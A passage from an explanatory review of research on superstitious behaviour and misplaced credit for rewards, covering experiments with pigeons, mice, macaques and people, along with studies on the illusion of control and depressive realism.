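| Light going off | 74% | 23% | 76% |
| Blackout | 68% | 34% | 67% |
| Three seconds of food | 48% | 40% | 54% |
| Blackout, after extra training | 75% | 35% | 70% |
| Food, after extra training | 64% | 38% | 63% |

In the extra training, the experimenters at first lit only the correct side key, then gradually returned to offering both. This seemed to help, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Only the differences between the light and food without this training were significant, so the ranking of blackout above food is less certain. All the birds also judged food before blackout, so they had had more practice by the time they reached the blackouts.

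The low score for food limits what we can infer about Skinner's pigeons from Killeen's result. In 1984, Killeen and Smith also found that pigeons judged the cause of food less accurately than the cause of a brief light in the hopper, and that accuracy fell further the longer the food lasted. Skinner's hopper stayed up for five seconds, so his birds' accuracy in judging what caused their meals may have been well below 80 to 90 percent.

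Poor judgment would not by itself make a bird superstitious, and the pigeons did not seem to credit themselves when unsure. They answered "I did it" on only 44 percent of trials after food, whereas such a tendency should have produced that answer more than half the time. Their main bias was toward the right-hand key, perhaps because the perch made it easier to reach. The birds for which that key meant "I did it" gave that answer 53 percent of the time, and the others 35 percent.

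Eating may also have made the birds forget what they had just done. Killeen and Smith thought that food speeds up forgetting, and in other experiments pigeons remembered a signal less well if they ate before they had to use it. Gomes-Ng and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that pigeons keep track of the answer by leaning toward the correct key. A bird has to leave that position to put its head into the hopper, but it can stay there during a blackout. In support, they cite an experiment by Davison in which pigeons answered by choosing a color instead of a position, and their accuracy after food was closer to their accuracy after blackouts.

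Under either explanation, the bird may have correctly registered the cause when the food arrived, then forgotten it while eating. The strengthening Skinner proposed would happen as the hopper appears, before any forgetting begins, so questioning the bird three seconds later cannot rule it out.

Asking about pecks also assumes that the pigeon perceives a peck as a single action. Killeen (1994), in *Mathematical Principles of Reinforcement*, argued that an animal's perception of its own behavior differs from the experimenter's. He tied reinforcement to short-term memory, in which the latest responses count most. A reward might then strengthen several neighboring or similar movements at once, and an experiment that records only pecks would miss this.

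### Dopamine in place of food

In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023) measured how reward changed the full range of a mouse's behavior in an open box. A wireless motion sensor tracked the mouse, and software sorted its behavior into about 34 types of movement. The experimenters chose one type as the target. Each time the mouse made that movement, a computer sent light into its brain to trigger a burst of dopamine, a chemical that helps reinforce actions. The burst was similar to what sugar produces in a hungry mouse.

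The mice had no food and no key or lever to approach. This removes a problem with the pigeon experiments, in which food could elicit movements by itself.

After 10 to 15 bursts, the 15 mice made the target movement significantly more often. They also made similar movements more often and very different ones less often, although only the target triggered dopamine. With further training, the target became the most common movement and some of the similar movements became less frequent again, but those most like the target mostly stayed more frequent than before training. Ten control mice, whose dopamine cells did not respond to light, showed none of these changes.

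The computer could have produced the same pattern by misclassifying similar movements as the target and rewarding them, but this happened only about once in 98,000 bursts.

Timing mattered as well as similarity. Early in training, the mice more often repeated movements they had made during a dopamine burst or in the 1.2 seconds before it, but not movements they made afterward. This looks like accidental reinforcement, because the earlier movements did not trigger the dopamine, though some may have helped by putting the mouse in position to make the target movement.

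Tang and colleagues then rewarded a second, quite different movement, and the mice switched to it. After the mice had learned it, the experimenters delivered the dopamine bursts at random times, at the same average rate. The movement declined, then recovered when it triggered dopamine again. Rewards unrelated to behavior therefore did not maintain even a well-trained movement, much as pigeons usually peck less when food becomes free. Giving random bursts to untrained mice would parallel Skinner's experiment more closely, since it would test whether the bursts can create a new habit.

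In a further experiment, dopamine came only after mice made two target movements in the right order, with other movements allowed in between. Fourteen of 15 mice learned the sequence. Mice that at first left long gaps between the two movements learned more slowly, and they often improved suddenly once the typical gap fell below two to four seconds. In these slower mice, the second movement became distinct from similar movements before the first one did. An earlier action can therefore gain credit after the action closest to the reward does, as the earlier action moves closer to the reward in time.

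### Monkeys that credit neighboring choices

Misplaced credit also affects choices between objects. In *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain* (2010), Walton, Behrens and colleagues had six macaques choose among three pictures on a touchscreen. Each picture had its own chance of producing a reward, and halfway through a 300-trial session a different picture became the best choice. The researchers then removed part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region above the eyes, from three of the monkeys.

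Before surgery, all six monkeys found the new best picture. Afterward, the three that had the surgery did not, even though they still learned which picture was best in the first half. They switched between pictures 1.6 to 4.7 times as often as before, so their problem was not that they clung to the old picture.

The operated monkeys mistakenly gave much of the credit for a reward to the picture they had mostly been choosing. Suppose a monkey chose picture A many times in a row, then tried picture B and got a reward. The reward should have made it more likely to choose B again. Instead, it made a return to A more likely, and the effect was stronger the longer the monkey had been choosing A.

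Credit also spread forward in time, to choices made after the reward. If a monkey was rewarded for choosing A shortly before it switched to B, it was more likely to stay with B. The third picture, which the monkey had not been choosing, got no credit, so the damage had not simply made the monkeys choose at random.

Healthy monkeys made both errors too, but their credit for the correct choice was much stronger and usually hid the errors. Surgery weakened credit for the correct choice but left misplaced credit about as strong as before. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this kind of misplaced credit in 1933, and psychologists call it the spread of effect.

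The forward spread of credit in monkeys differs from the result in mice, which did not repeat movements that followed a burst of dopamine. But the mouse data cover movements within about a second of the reward, while a monkey's next choice came a whole trial later.

Only three monkeys had the operation, so the evidence about the brain region needed support from other studies. Some of the later evidence comes from the same animals, whose data *Local and global reward learning in the lateral frontal cortex* reanalyzes. But Folloni, Fouragnan and colleagues (2021) used ultrasound, without surgery, to change how macaques assigned credit (*Ultrasound modulation of macaque prefrontal cortex selectively alters credit assignment–related activity*). The review *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* now places the critical area farther to the side than the areas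 Walton's group had set out to remove. According to the review, monkeys with damage there repeat choices made while rewards are generally plentiful, even if those choices did not produce the rewards.

Free food might affect a pigeon in a similar way, since frequent meals could encourage whatever the bird is doing, even if no particular movement comes just before the food.

### People who know the rule

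People can be told exactly what causes a reward, so if they still credit something else, ignorance is hard to accept as the explanation. Jocham, Brodersen and colleagues (2016), in *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution*, showed people shapes that crossed a screen one at a time. Participants could pay a small cost to choose a shape, and any reward for that choice came three seconds later, a delay they had practiced with before the experiment. Free rewards in a different color also appeared at random, and participants knew to ignore them.

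The 30 participants mostly credited the right choice. A reward made them much more likely to choose the shape they had picked about three seconds earlier. But it also made them more likely to repeat a choice made less than 1.5 seconds before the reward, even though they knew that choice could not have produced it. Jocham and colleagues compare this to superstitious behavior in conditioning experiments.

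The participants also made two errors like those of the operated monkeys. They gave some of the credit for a reward to shapes they had chosen often in the recent past, and they made more choices of every kind when free rewards were frequent.

In a second experiment, the instructions misled participants about which choice earned each reward. Every reward came after a short random delay, but participants were told in some blocks that it depended on their current choice, and in others that it depended on their choice one or two trials back. They credited whichever choice the instructions named. A false belief about timing can therefore lead people to credit the wrong action even when they follow the stated rule perfectly.

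Shahar, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Credit assignment to state-independent task representations*, tested whether people credit a reward to an irrelevant part of an action. Their 769 participants, aged 14 to 24, chose between pictures by pressing a left or right key. The pictures changed sides at random, and only the picture affected the chance of a reward.

People gave some of the credit for a reward to the key they had pressed, as well as to the picture they had chosen. A reward raised the chance of choosing the same picture again by 37 percentage points if the picture stayed on the same side, but by only 21 if it moved. Even when the next trial offered two different pictures, people were 4 points more likely to press the same key after a reward than after no reward. Practice did not reduce these effects, but they were weaker in people whose choices made more use of the task's structure.

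Some participants may not have fully understood that the side was irrelevant. To address this, Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, told half of their 504 participants a story about a wizard who buys colored leaves. The wind blows the leaves to the left or right, and the wizard cares only about their color. All participants had to answer every question on a quiz about the rules correctly before starting.

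When two new colors appeared, people who had heard the story chose the same side again 47 percent of the time after a reward and 44 percent after no reward. For people given plain instructions, the figures were 48 and 43 percent. All four figures are below 50 percent because people tended to switch sides whether or not they were rewarded. The story may have slightly reduced the reward's effect, but it did not remove it.

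Another 158 people played the story version for three days, 200 trials a day, and the influence of the irrelevant side was at least as strong on the third day as on the first. People who relied more on the side chose the better color less often and earned less money.

Ben-Artzi and colleagues also reversed the rule, so that the side mattered and the color did not, and people then credited the color. An objection like the one about lit keys and pigeons is that seeing a coin together with a particular side or color might make that side or color attractive, without any credit going to the act of choosing it. The effect remained in another experiment that controlled for this possibility.

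The effect was stronger in people with a smaller working memory, which holds information in mind during a task. *Working memory capacity estimates moderate value learning for outcome-irrelevant features* reports a similar relationship. *Assigning the right credit to the wrong action* reports that people in the general population who credited irrelevant features more also tended to be more compulsive. These correlations don't establish that misplaced credit causes compulsive habits.

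### Whether misplaced credit gets corrected

The mice are the best evidence that credit starts out broad and then narrows. They could learn to distinguish the target from its neighbors because a similar movement made on its own brought no dopamine. People can sometimes correct credit faster by reasoning. *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment* (Moran, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) found that when people learned only afterward which of several possible events had occurred, they used this information to assign credit for the reward.

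In both the monkeys and the human participants, misplaced credit existed alongside correct credit, which usually outweighed it. Among the people who played for three days, the misplaced credit did not fade with practice. They had to choose a side of the screen on every trial, and the left and right were about equally rewarding. Crediting a side therefore made their choices slightly worse but never led to an obvious mistake, which may be one reason the misplaced credit persisted.

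A pigeon that gets food regardless of what it does is in a similar position, because no other movement works better than its ritual. But the food also follows all its other movements, so each should get only a little credit. That may be why random dopamine did not maintain a trained movement in the mice.

The human experiments show accidental reinforcement in the literal sense. A key press that had no influence on a reward became more likely because the reward happened to follow it. But the effect was small and faded quickly. In the first experiment by Ben-Artzi and colleagues, a reward's influence on the choice of side fell by about half after one more trial and was hard to detect after two. Such a brief effect could sustain Skinner's loop only if chance rewards followed one another quickly.

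Pigeons might show a larger effect, since nobody can tell them to ignore the irrelevant movement. Still, Staddon and Simmelhag conceded that a few early meals could produce a brief superstition, and this short-lived effect fits that better than it fits a ritual that lasts for months.

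## Laboratory experiments on superstitious behavior in children and adults

Researchers have given children and adults rewards that did not depend on their actions, sometimes over many sessions, to find out whether small, short-lived errors in crediting actions for rewards can build up into rituals. Only a minority developed lasting rituals on their own. More did so when someone had told or shown them that a particular action worked.

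### A useless second button

In *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans* (Catania and Cutts, 1963), college students pressed two buttons for points. Only one button gave points, on a variable-interval (VI) 30-second schedule, but most students pressed both. *Intermittent consequences and problem solving* (Heltzer and Vyse, 1994) reports that most of these students also believed the working button gave points only after a certain number of presses on the other.

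Catania and Cutts explained the useless presses by what tended to come next, which was often a press on the working button that earned a point. A VI schedule makes this likely, because a point that falls due while a student is pressing the useless button waits for the next press on the working one. If points fall due at random, every 30 seconds on average, and none is waiting when the student leaves the working button, the chance that one is waiting $t$ seconds later is:

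$$P = 1 - e^{-t/30}$$

For a student who presses the working button twice a second, each press has about a 1.7 percent chance of earning a point. After five seconds on the useless button, the first press back on the working one has about a 15 percent chance. The students were therefore right that the working button was more likely to earn a point after a spell on the other one, but they mistakenly credited their presses on the useless button rather than the time that had passed.

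Catania and Cutts then introduced a changeover delay. After a press on the useless button, the working button could not deliver a reinforcer until a set time had passed. The delay reduced or stopped presses on the useless button, and Heltzer and Vyse report that the false beliefs disappeared too.

This experiment tests accidental pairing more directly than any other with people, because the experimenters changed how soon a reward could follow the useless response. But with the delay, each press on the useless button also postponed the next possible point, and the students may have stopped pressing it for that reason. Imposing the same delays at times unrelated to those presses would show whether the postponement mattered.

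Ingvarsson and Fernandez object instead that calling the presses superstitious assumes that reinforcement had increased them. They suggest that the change in the rules may have affected the pressing in some other way. Close pairings also weren't necessary for every superstition in the experiment. Some students had the delay from the start and still developed superstitions, and theirs were more complex.

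Unlike the food given to Skinner's pigeons, the students' points depended on pressing a button. The students' useless presses are more like the trips Eldridge's pigeons made to the invisible sphere. Those trips may have persisted because they were accidentally part of a sequence of actions that ended with food.

### Free marbles and free points

Wagner and Morris (1980; journal version 1987) followed Skinner's procedure more closely in *Acquisition of Superstitious Behavior with Children*. A mechanical clown gave marbles to 12 preschoolers regardless of what they did, every 15 seconds for six children and every 30 seconds for the other six. The children could later trade the marbles for toys. Observers scored videotapes for particular acts, such as touching the clown or making faces.

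Between a third and a half of the children showed evidence of a superstition. Another four had a dominant behavior that Wagner and Morris could not clearly call superstitious, and three did very little of any one thing. The interval made no difference, but with only six children in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

Wagner and Morris separately assessed how well the marbles worked as rewards. But a clown that dispenses marbles may prompt a child to touch it or make faces at it, much as a lit key prompts a pigeon to peck. To attribute these acts to accidental reinforcement, we would need to know that they depended on when the marbles came.

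Adults seem to be less susceptible. In 1987 Koichi Ono published an experiment with 20 undergraduates, each in a booth with three large levers. He gave them no particular task. A point arrived every 30 or 60 seconds, exactly for some students and on average for others, together with a red light and a short buzz. Three colored signals also came on, but they had no consistent relation to the points.

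Three students developed persistent superstitions:

- One kept pulling a lever in a pattern of several short pulls and then a long one.
- One touched many of the things in the booth.
- One responded differently depending on the colored signal, which is a sensory superstition. (The preschoolers in *Measuring preschoolers' superstitious tendencies* (2012) did something similar when they tapped a computer more during an irrelevant stimulus.)

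Heltzer and Vyse cite Ono's experiment as a demonstration that superstitious conditioning happens in people, and Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite it as a sign that such conditioning is uncommon. Both can be right, but it is hard to tell whether the student who touched things was behaving superstitiously, because someone searching the booth for whatever produced the points would have done the same.

In 2020, Rey and colleagues looked for accidental reinforcement by giving students two response options on a computer. They first rewarded students for one of these, the target response, and later delivered rewards at varying times regardless of what the students did. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that three of nine students temporarily made the other response more often when rewards did not depend on their responses. None of the three did so again when the experimenters repeated this condition,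 so the increases may have been chance fluctuations in behavior.

In Rey's first experiment, the average contingency strength for the other response, a measure similar to ΔP, was −0.55. The negative value means that free rewards tended to arrive when the students had not just made that response. In the second experiment, four of the nine students had a positive value in one session, but again this did not repeat. There were therefore few opportunities for accidental reinforcement. The results are good evidence that free rewards rarely produce accidental reinforcement, but weaker evidence about what would happen if chance pairings were frequent.

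Accidental pairings of a response with a reward should be more frequent under differential reinforcement of other behavior (DRO), which delivers a reward if the person has not made the target response for a set time. The reward will then often follow whatever the person is doing instead. In Rey's experiment, students made the other response more often under DRO than under free rewards, but the increase usually did not last, even though the target response stayed rare.

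Hangen, Romero and colleagues (2020), in *"Other" behavior and the DRO*, say that an earlier experiment by Jessel and colleagues provided some evidence that DRO strengthens other behavior. All 13 students in that experiment made the other response more than the target response during at least one exposure to DRO. But the other response could have exceeded the target response without increasing, because DRO makes the target response less frequent by withholding rewards after it.

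### Rules that people make up for themselves

When a person pulls a lever and then receives a point, the point may directly strengthen pulling, as Skinner proposed for pigeons. But the person may also suspect that pulling produced the point, and pull again to find out. Pulling becomes more frequent in both cases, so the behavior alone does not show which process is responsible.

Ingvarsson and Fernandez consider the second explanation at least as plausible as the first. They argue that people have long experience of following rules and may make up their own to explain a coincidence. In the review *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans* (1990), Ono called for research on verbal control and pointed out that many superstitions in human society guide behavior through words.

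On a fixed-interval (FI) schedule, one press after the interval earns the reward. Heltzer and Vyse report that infants on these schedules respond in the same pattern as other animals, which typically pause after a reward and then respond faster as the next one approaches. Adults usually either press fast throughout, often hundreds of times per interval, or press very little, sometimes only once.

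In interviews afterward, the fast pressers said the reward depended on the number of presses, and the slow ones said it depended on time. People seem to have been following their own rules, but they could also have formed the rules from their behavior, since someone who presses hundreds of times before every reward never finds out that one press would be enough.

Heltzer and Vyse measured the rules that students formed about how to earn points. Their 24 students used two keys to move a circle through a five-by-five grid, one key for down and the other for right. Any of the 70 possible routes from the top left corner to the bottom right could earn a point. One group of eight got a point for every completed route, another for every second one, and the third for a random half. Each student had 250 trials and was told to discover how points were earned and not to worry about the total.

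At the end, the students wrote down what they had to do to earn points. The researchers called a rule superstitious if it included a condition that was not in effect, such as a particular route or square. One student who received points every time wrote such a rule, as did two who received them every second time and six who received them at random.

The students rewarded every second time and those rewarded at random earned similar numbers of points, so the difference in their beliefs came from the unpredictability of the points rather than how few there were. Random rewards make it easy to confirm a false rule. If each route earns a point half the time, a given route has a one in eight chance of earning a point three times in a row, so a student who tries eight routes three times each can expect about one to work every time. When every second attempt earns a point, the alternation is easier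 to spot. One student in that group described giving up looking for a pattern after realizing that the points alternated "no matter how I moved the circle".

The three groups did not differ in how varied their routes were, so the false rules did not show up as more repetitive behavior. Among those paid at random, the two students without a superstitious rule repeated a favorite route most often, and an observer who saw only their key presses might have thought they were the superstitious ones. Repeating the route let them see that the same presses sometimes paid and sometimes didn't.

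Some of the false rules were tentative, since students who received points at random were also more likely to say they were unsure. The question "What do you have to do to earn points?" may also have encouraged them to come up with a rule.

Aeschleman and colleagues (2003) also relied on what participants said. As Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe the experiments, some participants tried to keep the word "good" on a computer screen, and others tried to stop the word "bad" from appearing. Regardless of their responses, the word came up every six seconds or every six minutes in one experiment, and every 15 seconds or never in the other.

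People trying to prevent the word "bad" from appearing were most confident that they had found a method when it appeared rarely or never. Whatever they did, the word usually did not appear, so they had few failures to learn from. Aeschleman and colleagues concluded that superstition is more likely when people seem to be escaping something unpleasant, especially if it is infrequent.

Studying very young infants avoids the problem of self-made rules because they have no language. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment in which Bloom and Esposito gave three-month-olds social attention. The babies made about as many sounds when the attention came regardless of what they did as when it depended on their making sounds. They made just as many under a differential reinforcement of other behavior (DRO) rule, which delivered attention only after five seconds without a sound. Since that rule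 kept sounds and attention apart, accidental reinforcement is a poor explanation for the sounds. The attention itself probably prompted them.

### Rituals learned from other people

In 1989, Higgins, Morris and Johnson tested whether preschoolers would adopt a superstition from someone else. During some periods, rewards came at varying intervals that averaged 15 seconds, and during others no rewards came. Nothing the children did affected the rewards.

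The experimenters told three children that a certain response produced the rewards, and two of them kept making the response for more than 20 sessions. Another five children watched a video of one of the first three responding, and two of the five also kept responding for more than 15 sessions. Ten children who had neither the instruction nor the video generally didn't respond.

The children who persisted did so only in the periods when rewards came. The instruction or the video evidently got the response started, and free rewards seem to have helped keep it going, as in some of the pigeon experiments. But the children might also have adopted a more specific rule, that the response works only at some times.

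*Behavior and illusions* (Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues, 2018) built on this experiment to test whether a superstition could persist as the people who held it were replaced. Participants could click a rectangle on a computer screen. While the rectangle was one color, they received 10 points at varying times whether or not they clicked, and while it was another color, they received none.

Ten people did the task alone, in three sessions of about six and a half minutes. Another 28 did it in four chains. Each person in a chain watched someone else do the task, then took over while a newcomer watched. The first person in every chain was secretly working with the experimenters and clicked only during the color that brought points.

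In two of the chains, the colors kept their meanings, and 11 of the 12 participants clicked only during the color with points, as the first person had. The exception was the last person in one chain. In the other of these two chains, participants also gave their successors instructions. In the remaining two chains, the experimenters changed the colors with each new person, and all 16 participants clicked during both colors.

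People in the chains where the colors kept their meanings also rated their control higher than people working alone did. But copying is enough to explain their clicking. To find out whether the free points also contributed, the experimenters would have needed a chain that received no points.

The people who worked alone started to doubt their control after one session. Their median rating of it, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from 5 after the first session to 0 after the second, and most of them clicked less over time. Each member of a chain worked for only one session, so a replacement arrived at about the point when people working alone were giving up. A group might maintain a superstition this way even if none of its members would have held it for long.

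Kansala and colleagues suggest how a community might adopt an extreme ritual. During a drought, people may begin with prayers and turn to dances or sacrifices as they become more desperate. The drought eventually ends anyway, and the most extreme measures are the most likely to have come just before the rain. This is a plausible way for a misleading pairing to arise, but the argument rests on examples, not an experiment.

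### Seeing an order in random rewards

People can also act as if one option were better than another when both are equally good. Researchers first studied this form of superstition in monkeys, using a task they later gave to people.

In *Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement* (Jin, Jensen and colleagues, 2022), three rhesus monkeys chose between two pictures at a time, drawn from one of two sets of five. One set had a hidden ranking, and choosing the higher-ranked picture earned a reward. In the other set, rewards were random. Trials switched unpredictably between the two sets, and the monkeys were given no cue about which set they were seeing.

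The monkeys learned the real ranking. They treated the random set as if it had a ranking too, with consistent preferences that carried over to pairs they had not seen in training. Chance rewards could have produced these preferences through a feedback loop like the one Skinner described, starting with whichever pictures happened to be rewarded early.

To test this, Jin and colleagues ran some sessions in which a picture became less likely to give a reward if the monkey had recently chosen it, so having favorites reduced the monkeys' rewards. Their preferences weakened but did not disappear. A simple learning algorithm that estimates each picture's value from past rewards formed preferences under the original rule but not under this one, so accidental reinforcement of individual choices probably does not fully explain the monkeys' behavior.

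Jin, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning of predictable rules mixed with random reinforcement in humans*, found that 40 percent of people failed to learn even the real ranking. Most of those who did learn it also ordered the randomly rewarded pictures, and those with stronger preferences were more confident in the order they reported. When having favorites lowered their scores, about 35 percent of the learners still kept an ordering. A later experiment, *Superstitious Ordering Despite Discouragement*, also found that people formed orderings when the rewards worked against it.

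People had good reason to look for a ranking in this task, since half of the pictures had one. They may have extended a correct rule to pictures it did not apply to. Some may also have liked certain pictures more, which would produce a consistent order without any false belief about rewards.

### A proposal about free will

Kansala and colleagues apply superstitious conditioning to the feeling of choosing freely. They assume that earlier causes determine everything we do. In their model, the experience of deciding and the action both result from brain activity. Because the two repeatedly occur close together, people learn to treat the decision as the cause of the action.

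The model is a hypothesis, not an experimental finding. Kansala and colleagues support it with an experiment in which magnetic brain stimulation influenced whether people moved a left or right finger, even though they still felt that the choice was their own. This suggests that the feeling of choosing can be mistaken, but not that people acquire it through accidental reinforcement. Testing that would require changing how closely actions follow decisions and seeing whether the feeling changes.

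### How common the effect is and what it depends on

As a rough estimate, one in five people develop lasting rituals on their own. This figure comes from three groups that had not been told or shown what to do. About five of Wagner and Morris's 12 children and three of Ono's 20 students developed a lasting ritual, but practically none of the ten children in Higgins's comparison group did, for a total of about eight of 42. The researchers did not all count the same things as rituals, so the true figure could easily be half or twice as large.

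Instruction and example made a large difference. Higgins and colleagues told or showed eight children what to do, and four of them kept responding for many sessions. The value of the reward may matter too. In an earlier experiment by Benvenuti and colleagues with 40 students, those who expected to exchange their free points for photocopy vouchers responded more and rated their control higher than those who received only points.

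Delays between an action and its outcome can also encourage needless rituals. *When is a causal illusion an illusion?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2024) cites an experiment by Rudski in which, when the delay was longer, people had more trouble detecting their influence on the outcome and repeated the same sequence of responses more, although the outcome did not require it.

Gomes-Ng and colleagues asked 371 students to report whether they had caused an event, as pigeons had done in an earlier version of the task. The students were right about 80 percent of the time, roughly as often as Killeen's pigeons had been with a light. When they were wrong, they tended to say they had caused events they had not, especially when they had gained points. But they received feedback after every answer, which someone with a lucky routine seldom gets, and they improved quickly from near chance.

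## Judging control over outcomes that come by chance

Gomes-Ng's students judged one event at a time, but people deciding whether a remedy works have to judge a series of events. An illusion of control is the judgment that one's actions influence an outcome that does not depend on them. Causal illusion is the broader term for believing that one event causes another when it doesn't, whether or not the person acted.

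### The standard task

In an early experiment, reported in *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes* (Jenkins and Ward, 1965), people chose between two responses on 60 trials and then judged how far the outcome depended on their choice. Most later versions ask people to act or not act. *Testing for Depressive Realism in a Clinically Depressed Sample* (Venkatesh, Moulds and Mitchell, 2018) describes a typical one. On each of 40 trials, participants had three seconds to press a button or leave it alone, and then a light bulb on the screen either came on or stayed off. It came on in 30 of the 40 trials, in random order, whatever they did. At the end they rated their control from 0 to 100, and the correct answer was 0. In a common medical version, the participant plays a doctor who decides whether to give each patient a fictitious drug.

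Suppose someone acts on 30 of 40 trials, and the outcome occurs 80 percent of the time either way:

| | Outcome | No outcome | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| Did not act | 8 | 2 | 80% |

The action makes no difference (ΔP = 0), but this person has seen 24 successes after acting and only 8 without acting, because they acted three times as often. If they count successes after acting and failures without acting as support for the idea that the action works, they get 26 trials for it and 14 against.

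In general, if someone acts on a proportion $a$ of trials and the outcome occurs on a proportion $q$, the share of trials that seem to fit is:

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

The share of trials in which action and success are both present or both absent is 65 percent in the example. It would be 50 percent for someone who acted on half the trials, however common the outcome, and 35 percent for someone who acted as often as in the table but succeeded only 20 percent of the time. Counting these trials is therefore most misleading when both the action and the outcome are frequent. Frequent action also leaves few trials without the action for comparison. There are only ten here, so one more success among them would raise their success rate by ten percentage points.

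### Choosing a lottery ticket

Langer (1975) defined the illusion of control as an expectation of personal success higher than the odds justify. She proposed that people become overconfident when a game of chance has features of a game of skill, such as choice, competition, familiarity or involvement.

*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes two of Langer's lottery experiments. In one, 53 office workers paid $1 each for a ticket with a picture of a football player on it. Of these, 27 chose their ticket and 26 took the one they were handed. Before the draw, Langer asked them how much they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average, while those who had been handed one wanted $1.96.

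In the other experiment, Langer varied how involved people were in the lottery. Some people learned their three lottery numbers over several days, and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to exchange their tickets for ones in a lottery with better odds. Of the people who learned their numbers over several days, 64 percent kept their original ticket, compared with 32 percent of those who learned them all at once.

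People may ask a high price for a ticket without expecting it to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that the choosers may have picked a player they liked, or may have dreaded the regret of selling a ticket that then won. They ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants to test whether choice makes people feel more likely to succeed. In one, people chose or were given three numbers from one to six, and won if the computer drew one of them. On a nine-point scale, choosers rated their chance of winning at 5.49, and those given numbers rated theirs at 5.45, a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Choosers didn't bet more in later lotteries either.

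Choosing did seem to raise confidence when the prize was in one of several boxes, because a minority of choosers rated their own box as more likely to win. But when Klusowski and colleagues took ratings before the choice as well as after it, they found that these people had already favored the box before choosing it. Suppose, for example, that 30 percent of people believe the middle one of three tickets is lucky. If everyone chooses, 30 percent will hold a ticket they consider lucky. If the experimenter hands out tickets at random, only 10 percent will. The choosers will be more confident on average, even though choosing didn't make anyone more confident in a ticket.

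Clark and Wohl reply that real lottery players do pick birthdays and other special numbers, so choosing lets them act on a belief that the game involves more than chance. That seems right, but it is no longer an argument that choosing creates the belief. Klusowski and colleagues did not test involvement, for which the evidence is mixed. Using coin tosses and dice, Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec had trouble reproducing Langer's effects on confidence and betting.

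People sometimes confuse skill with chance, especially when young. In *Perceived Contingency of Skill and Chance Events* (Weisz, Yeates and colleagues, 1982), people guessed which of two face-down cards had a certain color, then predicted how other players would do. Kindergarteners expected a very smart player to win 5.85 of six chips and a player who was not so smart to win 1.65. College students predicted 3.92 and 3.06, a much smaller difference.

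### How often people act and succeed

In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students press or not press a button and then judge how much control they had over a green light. Students who were not depressed overestimated their control when the light came on often, or when they wanted it to. Later experiments found the same effect of frequency. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* explains that people rate their control over an uncontrollable outcome higher when it occurs 75 percent of the time, whether or not they act, than when it is rare.

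Helena Matute proposed in *Illusion of Control* (1996) that how often people act also affects how much control they think they have. She told some participants to try to obtain the outcome and others to behave like scientists and find out how much control they had. People trying to obtain something tend to act on most trials, which is sensible if acting has no drawback and might help. But they then learn little about what happens when they don't act. In her experiments, the more active participants had stronger illusions of control.

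Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *Reducing the causal illusion*, changed how often people acted by telling them about a budget. In each experiment, about 200 people played doctors with 30 patients, and the recovery rate was 70 percent with or without the drug. Some people read that money for the drug was plentiful and others that it was tight, though everyone could afford to treat every patient. Those told it was tight used fewer doses. The description of the budget accounted for 10 percent of the variation in doses in the first experiment and 23 percent in the second (η² = 0.104 and 0.227).

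People with the tight budget also rated the drug as less effective in both experiments. Once the analysis accounted for the number of doses, the budget had no detectable further effect on the ratings. This fits Matute's proposal, but the statistics can't fully establish the direction of the effect, because doubts about the drug may have led people to use it less.

### Depressive realism

In Alloy and Abramson's study, depressed students judged their lack of control more accurately than nondepressed students did. Psychologists called this depressive realism, and it became popular as the idea that depressed people are "sadder but wiser".

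Depressed people may judge that they have less control over chance outcomes because they act less. In *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012) had 49 students try to make flashes appear by pressing a key. Students with more symptoms of depression pressed less (β = −0.52, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one) and gave slightly lower ratings of control (β = −0.27, p = 0.057). When the analysis held the rate of pressing constant, the relationship between symptoms and ratings almost vanished (β = −0.06).

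In a second study with 198 participants, Blanco and colleagues used instructions like Matute's to change how often people pressed. Symptoms of depression then no longer predicted ratings of control. This supports their explanation, but the instructions had only a small effect on the average rating. People told to investigate pressed on 48 percent of trials and rated their control at 26, while people told to produce the flashes pressed on 65 percent and rated it at 31. That five-point difference is only about one standard error.

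Another explanation concerns the gaps between trials, when nobody can act and nothing happens. Counting each gap as a trial without action or outcome adds 40 such trials to the table above. The success rate without the action then falls from 8 in 10 to 8 in 50, and ΔP rises from zero to 0.64. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* describes experiments by Rachel Msetfi and colleagues in which depressive realism appeared only when the gaps were long and the outcome frequent. They suggested that people who are not depressed include the gaps and depressed people do not. On this account, the depressed students were using less of the available information rather than being wiser. Whether the gaps should count is debatable, since people could not have acted during them.

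Msetfi and colleagues thought that depressed people might ignore the gaps because they are ruminating, or dwelling on their mood and its causes. Venkatesh and colleagues tested this with 28 clinically depressed people and 39 who were not depressed. Before the task, they had some participants ruminate and others think about neutral things. Gaps of 15 seconds and a frequent outcome should have favored depressive realism, but the groups did not differ, and all overestimated their control. An earlier study, *Depressive realism and clinical depression*, also found no general realism in depressed patients. When the patients seemed accurate, it was largely because they had applied the wrong method to poorer information.

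The best-known attempt at replication, *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022), found no relationship between depressive symptoms and realism in 246 online workers and 134 students. In Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser*, Alloy objected that it was not a direct replication. The researchers had asked participants for estimates throughout the task instead of only at the end, and the participants without depression had shown no illusion of control. The second point matters because an experiment can't show that depression protects people from an illusion if participants without depression don't have it.

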